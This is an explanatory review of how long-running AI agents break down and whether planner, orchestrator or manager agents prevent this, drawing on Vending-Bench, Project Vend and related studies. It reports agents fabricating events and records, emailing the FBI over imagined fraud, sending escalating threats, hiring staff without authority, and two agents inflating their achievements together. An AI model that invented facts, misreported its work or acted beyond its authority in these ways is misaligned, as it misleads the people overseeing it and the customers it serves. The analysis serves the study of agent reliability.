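# Planner agents and hierarchies of agents as a remedy for breakdowns in long-running AI agents

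## Agents, breakdowns and ways of arranging several agents

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. The tool may be a web search, a file editor or a command line. People now give agents tasks that last hours or days, and during these tasks agents sometimes fail in ways that go beyond ordinary mistakes. They get stuck repeating the same steps, contradict their own findings, respond to a crisis that does not exist or undo correct work. One proposed remedy is to divide the task among several agents, which work either in a fixed sequence or under one agent that plans or manages.

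### The loop and the growing context

Suppose a firm asks an agent for a report on the European market for electric cargo bikes, with no figure older than 2025 and a source for every figure. The agent reads the request and chooses to search the web. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the agent reads. The agent then reads the request, its search and the results, and chooses what to do next, such as opening a page, searching for something else or writing a paragraph. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the word "agent" to mean only a loop of this kind.

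A model's context is the text it receives when it chooses its next action. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next, so the context has to include the record of earlier steps, and it grows as the task goes on. After two hundred steps, the firm's request may be four lines at the top of several hundred pages of web text.

Models read text in tokens, units of roughly a word or less, and every model has a limit on how many it can take in. Recall weakens before that limit. According to Anthropic, a model gradually becomes less accurate at retrieving any given item from its context as the number of tokens grows. Its engineers attribute this partly to the architecture, which has to relate every token to every other, making n² pairs for n tokens, and partly to training data in which short texts outnumber long ones. To shorten the context, a developer can have the model summarise its record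 and continue from the summary. A more drastic option is a context reset, which saves the state of the work and continues with an empty context. Both require choosing what to keep, and a detail may turn out to matter only after it has been dropped.

### Breakdowns and ordinary errors

Many failures are simply wrong answers. For example, an agent might mistake a German sales figure for a European one and base a forecast on it. The work is coherent, but the conclusion is false. A breakdown differs in that the run loses something it already had.

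A meltdown occurs when an agent that has been working coherently, even if mistakenly, starts to loop, contradict itself or invent events partway through a run. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses the word in nearly this sense and counts invented tool results among the signs. In the bike report, an agent that has found half its figures might repeat one search thirty times and then quote a trade database it never opened.

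Coherence collapse is a breakdown specific to programming, in which an agent writes the right code and then overwrites it, or edits it back and forth without a lasting fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent wrote a correct repair at turn 34 and destroyed it fourteen steps later with an unnecessary edit.

Objective drift occurs when an agent gradually replaces its original goal or constraints with something else during a long run. For example, an agent asked to write a neutral market report might read forty manufacturers' brochures, then recommend one make of bike and include figures from 2019 that should have been left out. Drift is harder to spot than a loop because each step may look sensible given the one before.

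### Four ways to arrange the work

A single agent does all the work in one loop, with the request, every page and every draft in its context, so no information is lost in handoffs between agents. But only that agent can correct its errors, and it has to do so from a context where they are already recorded as fact. Khanal and colleagues suspect that this hurts performance. For some of the models they tested, success rates fell faster as tasks got longer than they would have if mistakes were independent, and they conclude that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong.

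In a sequential pipeline, agents work in a fixed order and each takes the previous one's output as its input. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising an early Anthropic catalogue of such patterns in December 2024, gives a minimal example in which one call to a model writes a document and a second translates it. In the bike example, a researcher collects the figures, an analyst makes the forecast, a writer drafts the text and an editor corrects it. The writer sees the forecast but not the web pages the figures came from. If the researcher mistook German sales for European ones, the analyst can catch the mistake only if something in the table looks odd. Agents in a plain pipeline also can't send work back.

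Other arrangements put one agent above another. A planner divides the task into sub-goals, and an executor carries them out. The planner sees the request, its two conditions and the executor's reports, for instance that it found prices for nine makers but not for two others. The executor sees its current sub-goal and the raw pages. Some planners also do replanning, which means revising the remaining sub-goals as reports come in. Each report gives them a chance to stop an error. A planner that writes its list only at the start has no such chance. Neither kind of planner can stop an error that leaves no trace in the executor's report.

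An orchestrator hands out work to several workers during the run and combines their results. It decides on the subtasks after seeing the particular request, which Anthropic's guide for developers says distinguishes it from a program that runs a fixed set of jobs side by side. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that works this way. A lead agent works out an approach, saves its plan and creates workers, each with its own context. For the bikes, one worker might research the makers, another the prices and a third the safety rules. The workers search, judge what they find and report back, and the lead agent either asks for more or writes up the results. A final agent adds the citations. In the version Anthropic describes, the workers cannot coordinate with each other. The lead agent waits for a whole batch of them to finish and cannot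 steer them in the meantime, so it cannot correct a worker that has misread its assignment until that worker reports.

Planners and orchestrators both create a hierarchy, in which one agent sets or approves the work of others. In *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an IBM explainer, Belcic and Stryker say the upper tier has broad responsibilities and delegates focused subtasks to the agents below it. A pipeline becomes a hierarchy only if one of its stages can reject another's work. Real systems mix the types. In Anthropic's system, for example, a lead agent plans, delegates and merges results, while the citation step is a stage in a pipeline.

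### What the division should gain, and what it costs

The most common argument for dividing work among several agents is that it shortens their contexts. Context isolation means showing each agent only the information it needs for its own part of the task. Anthropic estimates that a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent never has to read the rest. If long contexts cause breakdowns, both the worker and the lead agent should break down less often.

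Two findings weaken the simple argument for context isolation, which is that less text means fewer breakdowns. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models at five task lengths and found that success declined with the number of steps rather than with the length of the context. Capping the context made the decline steeper. Kim and colleagues found that agents spoiled nearly correct fixes about as often in short runs as in long ones. Neither result refutes context isolation, because capping one agent's context is not the same as giving a worker agent a well-chosen part of the job.

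Isolating agents also means that information is lost at each handover. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, illustrated this in June 2025 with an imagined clone of the game *Flappy Bird*. One sub-agent paints a background in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*, another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. Cognition argued that sending every agent the original request would not be enough, because important details may have come up later, in conversation or in tool results. Anthropic met a milder form of the problem in practice. When its lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

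Cognition advised sharing as much context as possible between agents, and repeated this advice in a later post. This is close to the opposite of context isolation. Which approach is right probably depends on how much the parts of a task constrain each other. An agent can collect bike prices without knowing what another has found about helmet laws, but agents making the bird and the background for the same game need to know about each other's work. Anthropic accepts much of this when it warns that tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding, were a poor fit for its research design at the time.

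Separating the goal from the details is meant to address objective drift. A planner's context holds the request and a series of short reports, so the condition about figures from 2025 does not get lost among web text. A single agent might do the same by keeping its goal in a notes file. Khanal and colleagues tested something similar by giving ten models a scratchpad whose contents reappeared in the context at every step. On the longer tasks, no model did better with the scratchpad and several did worse, apparently because the notes used up steps and space. This is stronger evidence against crude note-taking than for planners, since the agents could write whatever they liked and nobody held them to a goal.

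A manager's context grows as well. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside the context because the system cuts off a context that passes 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. A manager's mistakes also have wider effects than a worker's. If the planner leaves out the condition about recent figures, every executor below it will follow the faulty brief. Early versions of Anthropic's system created fifty workers for simple questions.

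Specialised roles give each agent its own instructions and tools. An analyst agent, for example, gets a spreadsheet but no web search, which rules out some mistakes. Anthropic lists oversized tool sets among the failures it sees most often. The benefit depends on how well a person or another agent divides the roles.

Finally, a second agent can check the first agent's work. An editor that did not write the forecast starts without the long record that made the error look reasonable. The check is most useful when the editor and the writer make independent errors, but two copies of one model reading the same text may well make the same ones. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists shared blind spots, repeated mistakes and groupthink among the ways groups of agents fail. It draws the list from Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent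 Systems* (2025), which warns more broadly that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe.

Developers pay for all of this by the token. In Anthropic's data, an agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a system of several agents used about fifteen times as many, so the system cost nearly four times as much as a single agent. Anthropic's later guide *When to use multi-agent systems* says that most teams do not need such a system, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

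### Why a higher score does not show fewer breakdowns

Researchers usually judge agents by pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, which doesn't measure how often agents melt down. For example, a single agent might attempt 100 market reports and get 60 right, with 30 coherent but wrong and 10 ending in a meltdown. If a team of agents got 75 right, with 15 coherent but wrong and 10 meltdowns, pass@1 would rise by fifteen points while meltdowns stayed just as common. If the team instead got 60 right and 40 coherent but wrong, pass@1 would be the same as the single agent's, even though the absence of meltdowns would help anyone supervising the team. Kim and colleagues point out that pass@1 also treats a coding agent that never found the fault the same as one that repaired it and then broke the repair.

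Repeating each task several times is a useful way to measure consistency, but it still measures only how runs end. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the model GPT-4o solved 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the failed attempts were incoherent or merely wrong.

The extra tokens that teams of agents use also make them harder to compare with single agents. Anthropic reports that its lead agent with workers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It also reports that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. It concludes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A team that finds more because it searches more widely is not necessarily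 less prone to loops or drift.

A few researchers have tried to measure breakdowns directly, and models with higher scores may even break down more often. Khanal and colleagues ran ten openly available models, each working alone, on 396 tasks, the longest of which would take a person two hours or more. On those longest tasks, the two models with the best partial-credit scores, MiniMax M2.5 (0.89 out of 1) and DeepSeek V3 (0.87), also had the highest meltdown rates, at 13% and 19% respectively. No other model exceeded 4%. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved about 8% of these tasks, had no meltdowns. The researchers attribute this pattern to stronger models attempting more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control, while weaker models work steadily and fail without a meltdown.

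The finding depends heavily on how the detector defined a meltdown. It computed the entropy of the last five tool calls, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of the calls, and flagged a meltdown when H rose above 1.711 bits. Entropy is high when the calls are spread over many tools, and five calls can exceed that threshold only if they include at least four different tools. The detector therefore picks up scattered tool use but misses the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent calls one tool five times in a row and H is zero. The test software separately stopped any run that made an identical call three times within six steps. Strong models may in fact melt down more, or they may just use a greater variety of tools.

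The same paper calls splitting a task into parts the most powerful remedy available, but the researchers calculated that benefit from their scores and did not test it. Their calculation also uses the success rate of a single short part as the success rate of the whole task. To show that a planner or a hierarchy prevents breakdowns, an experiment has to count them, either by reading the runs or by using a detector that agrees with people who have read them. It also has to include a single agent for comparison, with the same model, the same tasks and a similar token budget.

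## How agents working alone break down on long tasks

Breakdowns are easiest to see in a simple job that goes on for a very long time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a simulated vending machine to run. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. To make money, it has to find suppliers on the web, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these tasks is easy, and the difficulty comes from repeating them for months of simulated time.

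### A simulated shop

Another model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies, using facts about real wholesalers. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, weather, day of the week and product range. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. It stops early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

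At each step the agent reads only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes and look them up later. It can't touch the machine, so it manages a sub-agent that fills the slots, collects the cash and changes the prices, standing in for a human or robot helper. Backlund and Petersson added the sub-agent for realism and did not run the shop without it, so we can't tell from their results whether delegating helped.

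They ran each of nine models five times. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played for five hours.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the 30,000 tokens filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
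| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Over five runs with the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the person, but only three runs made a profit and at least one sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked each product's daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed.

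### How the runs went wrong

Most of the failures began with one small mistake. A supplier's email gives an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumes the goods have arrived, although they may come later in the day. It sends the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the goods aren't there. Waiting a few hours would solve the problem.

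In Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent also mistakenly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual condition is ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts. At message 245 it emailed a notice that the business was closing, but the simulation has no such option and kept charging the $2 fee. By message 311 Sonnet was reporting unauthorised charges, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI about a cyber financial crime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for the police. It listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack, so it had nearly all of its starting money when it gave up. The run continued to message 1,076, but the agent did no more business.

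OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery in its worst run, and it also tried to find someone to fix the problem. Then it began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences. It would write that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that does so, and it continued like this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats whose deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second.

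Some runs drifted less dramatically. In its second-shortest run, Sonnet attributed poor sales to the location, but sales were poor because it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine. It began looking into permits and arranging meetings about other sites, a clear case of objective drift.

Agents rarely recovered. In one run that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Eventually it went back to an old delivery email, noticed the date, restocked the machine and made some sales. A second agent could have helped much earlier by checking the stock directly, but one that read only the first agent's reports of a system failure would have had little reason to doubt them.

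Newer models earn much more. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. Agents run the business for a simulated year, again starting with $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average at the launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. These bank balances don't measure how often agents melt down, but an agent that often stopped running the business for months could hardly average $8,000.

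### Whether a full context explains the failures

Backlund and Petersson concluded that having too much text to read can't fully explain why the agents failed. Sonnet's context stopped growing once it reached its limit of 30,000 tokens, but Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

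That correlation is weak evidence, because a single model accounts for it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its memory on day 111, far later than any other model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. The table therefore can't rule out that full memories cause failures, though it doesn't show that they do, since a model that does little each day will reach both points later. An agent also starts to lose its oldest text when its memory fills, so failures some weeks later are roughly what one would expect if lost information were to blame.

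Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of memory, and the agents with more memory did worse. Even those with 10,000 tokens declined over time. This counts against lost information as the main cause of the decline, although the experiment used only five runs per setting and one fairly weak model. Mittal found the opposite, with a steeper decline when he capped the context. A planner that keeps contexts short may address only part of the problem.

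### Counting meltdowns

Reading a few dozen runs by hand shows what a meltdown looks like but not how common meltdowns are. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect them automatically in 23,392 runs. Ten models attempted each task three times with a scratchpad and three times without, on tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Without the scratchpad, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person five minutes or less to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more.

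The size of the fall varied widely by type of task. On a partial-credit score from 0 to 1, programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming. The number of actions seems to affect the score more than the time a person would need.

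Meltdown rates did not rise steadily with task length. DeepSeek V3's rate was 4%, 10% and 5% on the three shorter groups of tasks and 19% on the longest. On the longest tasks, its meltdowns typically began at about step 17.

The entropy detector misses more than loops on a single tool, because it registers only which tools the agent used and not what the agent asked them to do. Five calls can divide among tools in only seven ways, each with a fixed entropy:

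| Calls per tool | Entropy in bits | Above the 1.711 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

Even a loop that alternates between two or three tools stays below the threshold, although Khanal and colleagues count looping as part of a meltdown. Their example of disorganised behaviour is an agent that reads, writes, reads, searches, reads and writes. The detector would miss it, because no five consecutive calls score above 1.52. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, saves a file, reads it back and runs a command gets the maximum score, even though it is working sensibly.

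The detector also requires entropy to be higher than it was five steps earlier by more than a set margin, which should have prevented some of these false alarms by counting only sudden spikes. But the full study set this margin to zero, so any increase counted. Khanal and colleagues say they tuned the thresholds on human-labelled runs, but they don't report how often the detector agreed with the labels.

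This weakens their explanation that strong models' ambitious strategies spiral out of control. One of their examples is an agent that repeatedly calls the same tool with slightly different requests, which would lower the entropy. So the 19% is best read as the share of runs in which DeepSeek V3 used a wide mix of tools in quick succession.

Khanal and colleagues propose resetting the context whenever the detector fires, but have not tried it. With the current detector, resets would interrupt some healthy runs and fail to stop the simplest loops.

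The scratchpad didn't help any model, and that result doesn't depend on the detector. The notes did the most harm to Kimi K2.5 and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.14 and 0.13 points of partial credit on the two longer groups of tasks. In the vending-machine test, Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked at one again. The agent had to look up its notes in one study and couldn't avoid seeing them in the other, and neither study found evidence that writing things down is enough. Neither measured whether notes made meltdowns rarer.

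### Correct code, later destroyed

In programming, researchers can compare an agent's edits with a known repair to see whether it had found the right code before it failed. Kim and colleagues did this for 16,758 runs on bugs from open-source projects, using seven models and three agent programs. With two of those programs, the five stronger models found and edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs but still submitted a bad repair.

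Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures of this kind, all from one agent program, and classed 39.7% of them as coherence collapse. In 97 of these runs, the agent wrote something close to the known repair and then overwrote or spoiled it. In the other 266, the agent tried to edit the right file at least three times without producing a lasting fix, which the researchers call confused thrashing.

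In one case of thrashing, GPT-5 had to fix how a web framework reads two-digit years. At turn 22 it edited the right passage but took the wrong approach, and at turn 28 it reworked that edit. Its next two edits failed because it tried to replace text that its earlier changes had removed. It ended up submitting a change to an unrelated file.

GPT-5 never had the right code in that run, and the same seems true of many other runs in the group. The sorting rule labels runs as thrashing after removing most of those whose edits resembled the known repair, so the group consists mostly of runs in which the agent edited the right file but kept failing to fix the bug. If coherence collapse means reaching the right code and then losing it, only the 97 spoiled repairs clearly qualify, about one in ten of the 914.

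The overall classification is fairly reproducible. A second member of the team labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 90 at the broadest level. The person labelled the other ten as coherence collapses, but the rule did not. Changing the rule's thresholds moved the total between 36% and 56%.

Thrashing made up 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. Long runs may cause thrashing, but Kim and colleagues point out that thrashing also makes runs long. Spoiled repairs stayed at 10–11% of failures regardless of run length. The median gap between the nearly correct edit and the one that ruined it was only six steps, so an executor that received the bug as one short sub-goal would probably still make both edits in the same context. Dividing the task more finely would therefore not obviously prevent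 the second edit from ruining the repair.

Checkpointing is a more direct remedy. The software runs the tests after each edit and freezes any version that passes, so that later edits can't replace it. In five of the 97 runs, the lost edit was identical to the known repair apart from spacing. Kim and colleagues submitted those five edits to the benchmark's tests and, as expected, all of them passed. They did not rerun any agent with checkpoints, but estimated that the method could recover at most 30 of the 97 runs, counting 25 further edits that came close to the known repair. A simple version could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Checkpointing also needs a test that recognises the repair, and new bug reports often lack the kind of test that a benchmark supplies.

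Their other remedy relies on agreement between models. For each of 500 bugs, they listed the files that at least three of six other models had opened. Whenever GPT-5 opened a listed file, the software sent it a message saying the file was relevant. GPT-5's pass@1 rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, as it fixed 39 bugs it had failed to fix without the messages and failed on 24 it had fixed without them. The gain is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the messages had no effect (p = 0.08). Only about half of the listed files were part of the repair. Kim and colleagues did not report whether spoiled repairs became rarer, and it is not obvious how a message about which file to edit would stop an agent from overwriting a good edit in the right file.

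Neither remedy needs a planner. A checkpoint is ordinary software with no language model. A fair test of whether a planner cures coherence collapse would have to compare it with a checkpoint.

### What goes wrong as tasks grow

Coding and shopkeeping are narrow settings. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for common causes of breakdowns across web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated two-armed robot. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. For the web and operating-system tests, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time.

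As tasks got longer, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on web tasks and later on database tasks. Part of this decline would occur even if length had no effect on the agents, because an agent that completes 90% of single tasks will complete five in a row only 59% of the time. The sharp drop is therefore weaker evidence of a breakdown than it looks, and the diagnosis of the failed runs is more useful.

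Wang and colleagues had a language model read those runs and assign each failure to one or more of seven causes. About 72.5% of the failures fell under four causes that arise during the run, which they call process-level risks: misreading the surroundings, misreading the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier errors. The other 27.5% came from false assumptions, losing information from the context and forgetting information that was still in it. The model's labels matched one person's well on 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two people matched each other less well (κ = 0.61), so assigning causes takes some judgement.

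Forgetting something still in the context is the closest of the seven to objective drift. In one example, a shopping agent sets a filter for new goods but, after a lot of browsing, puts a renewed item in the basket, even though the condition is still in its context. A planner that restated the condition with each sub-goal might have prevented this, but a larger context would not have helped.

Wang and colleagues recommend hierarchical planning, with checks on the plan during the run, but they didn't test either. Their database results give some reason for caution, because the success rate fell sharply there too, even though the system already divided the work among components. One picks the relevant tables, another splits the question into parts, and a third runs the query and repairs it. No single agent did the same work for comparison, so we can't tell whether dividing it delayed the fall.

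### Errors that lead to more errors

Models also fail on long tasks when they are given the plan, so bad planning can't explain every failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

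If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. This probability falls to 50% at t = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer runs without a mistake, provided that accuracy stays the same throughout.

In a test by Sinha and colleagues, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy at each turn also fell as the runs went on. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make all later turns count as errors.

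To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, making every previous answer correct in some versions and inserting wrong answers at a chosen rate in others. They then compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. The records had the same format and number of turns, so the errors themselves must have caused this further drop.

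Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text. The likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. They did not test this explanation directly, but the effect itself is the best mechanical reason to expect fresh contexts to help, because a new executor that receives a short sub-goal does not read its predecessor's failed attempts. A plan alone would not be enough, since these models already had a perfect one.

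In their experiment, Sinha and colleagues knew the right totals and could put them in the record. But in a real handover, an agent that saves the state of its work before a reset doesn't know which parts are wrong. If Sonnet had passed on a note saying that its order had arrived and the machine was broken, its successor would have started from the same false belief, with less of the evidence that might have corrected it.

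The effect of earlier mistakes in the context also depends on the kind of model. Larger models were no less prone to it, and among models that answer immediately, it grew with size. But Sinha and colleagues report that recent "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, are not affected. These models can also do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions without writing out its working, while its thinking counterpart, R1, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

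Since most leading models now work this way, fresh contexts may help them less than the experiment suggests. But adding numbers is a narrow test, because a wrong total gives a model no reason to do the next sum differently. A false belief about a delivery can lead an agent to choose the wrong next step. The o3-mini agent, which ran on a thinking model, still spent 1,300 messages announcing the next day.

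## A manager agent for an AI shopkeeper: Project Vend

In 2025 Andon Labs, which had built the simulated vending machine, helped Anthropic open a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first one agent ran the shop. The two companies later added a second agent as its chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving money away. The shop improved, but the manager may have contributed little to that, and on some nights the two agents lost track of the business together.

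### One agent and a fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and keep notes, and it was instructed to make a profit. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

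Claudius lost money. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to the codes but brought them back within days. These were mostly ordinary errors, though the return of the codes looks like a small case of objective drift.

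Claudius also had one serious breakdown. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee of the company pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

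Claudius then fabricated another event, a meeting at which security explained that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It recorded the meeting in its notes and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how the agent recovered.

### A chief executive with targets and a veto

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers what followed. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had a manager agent named Seymour Cash. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Petersson said that Claudius had tended to agree whenever someone asked for a free item, as a helpful assistant would. Andon Labs therefore wanted a second agent to keep track of it, and instructed that agent to put profit first.

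Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for agents. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, and required the chief executive's approval for every financial decision and a margin of at least 50% on every price. The same message compared revenue of $2,649.20 with a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference by about $64.

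Some of the figures suggest that the manager worked. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that each of these gave up all the revenue, while a discount gives up some or all of the margin. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer and approved about eight times as many, so it blocked roughly one in nine. Anthropic published counts but no dollar amounts, so the net cost of this leniency is unknown. Some of the refunds may have been for orders that had gone wrong. Even so, Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

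Backlund told Latent Space that Cash would start out strict about margins, then agree to an exception when Claudius argued that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount. After enough of these exchanges, the two held the same view. An approval rule gives a manager little protection if it learns about each case from a subordinate that already favors approval.

The rule also worked only if Claudius asked for approval. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It mentioned needing the chief executive's approval only after someone else objected that it had no authority to hire. Employees also persuaded Claudius, during a vote on the new chief executive's name, that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step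 in and give the job to Cash.

### Two agents break down together

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been talking all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "eternal transcendence infinite complete" and claimed that 12 hours and 47 minutes of work had produced growth from nothing to $527, plus an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement, repeated Cash's phrases with a tick beside each, and counted 27 notes chronicling the journey. Even at its largest, the business had machines in only three cities on two continents, not the four continents Cash had claimed.

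This was a meltdown, with both looping and invented events, that two agents produced together. In phase one, people had contradicted Claudius when it claimed to be human, but in the overnight channel each message agreed with the last and expanded on it. Petersson guesses that after a few hours the agents' contexts held mostly their own messages and little outside information, so both reverted to habits from their training. This fits a finding by Sinha and colleagues that a model makes more mistakes when its context is already full of them, but nobody has tested the explanation on the shop. Anthropic compares the exchanges to a "spiritual bliss" state it had already documented in Claude 4 models, so the behavior was not specific to running a shop.

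A single agent can also work itself into a frenzy. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a shop in which two agents handled daily operations under a chief executive agent. Over several months, neither tried to overrule or get around the chief executive. But the chief executive, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, became frantic when customers wanted refunds and the Andon Labs staff who handled them by hand had not replied for a while. In its private reasoning, it wrote in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire, and it created many useless notes and tasks. In the simulation, Sonnet had reacted to its $2 fee in much the same way.

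Andon Labs found that agents often used their most inflated language when writing to each other, and that in extreme cases the sense of urgency kept them from using their tools efficiently. Its evidence that working with other agents makes the problem worse comes from reading the messages, because it did not count how often the problem occurred with one agent and with several. At Anthropic's shop, more forceful instructions eventually stopped the all-night conversations.

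### A manager with the same blind spots

The two agents could also reason coherently and still both be wrong. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans this kind of contract. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised. Many human managers would have missed that law too, so this failure is less telling than the hundreds of approvals.

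Anthropic attributes the manager's poor record to the fact that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model, and so shared many blind spots. Its report on phase one had warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts one in five of the bad deals it is offered, and a manager reviewing those it accepts also misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad deal in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same deals, one in five still gets through, and the approval step adds expense without stopping any of them. Cash had very different instructions from Claudius, but they evidently didn't make its judgement independent.

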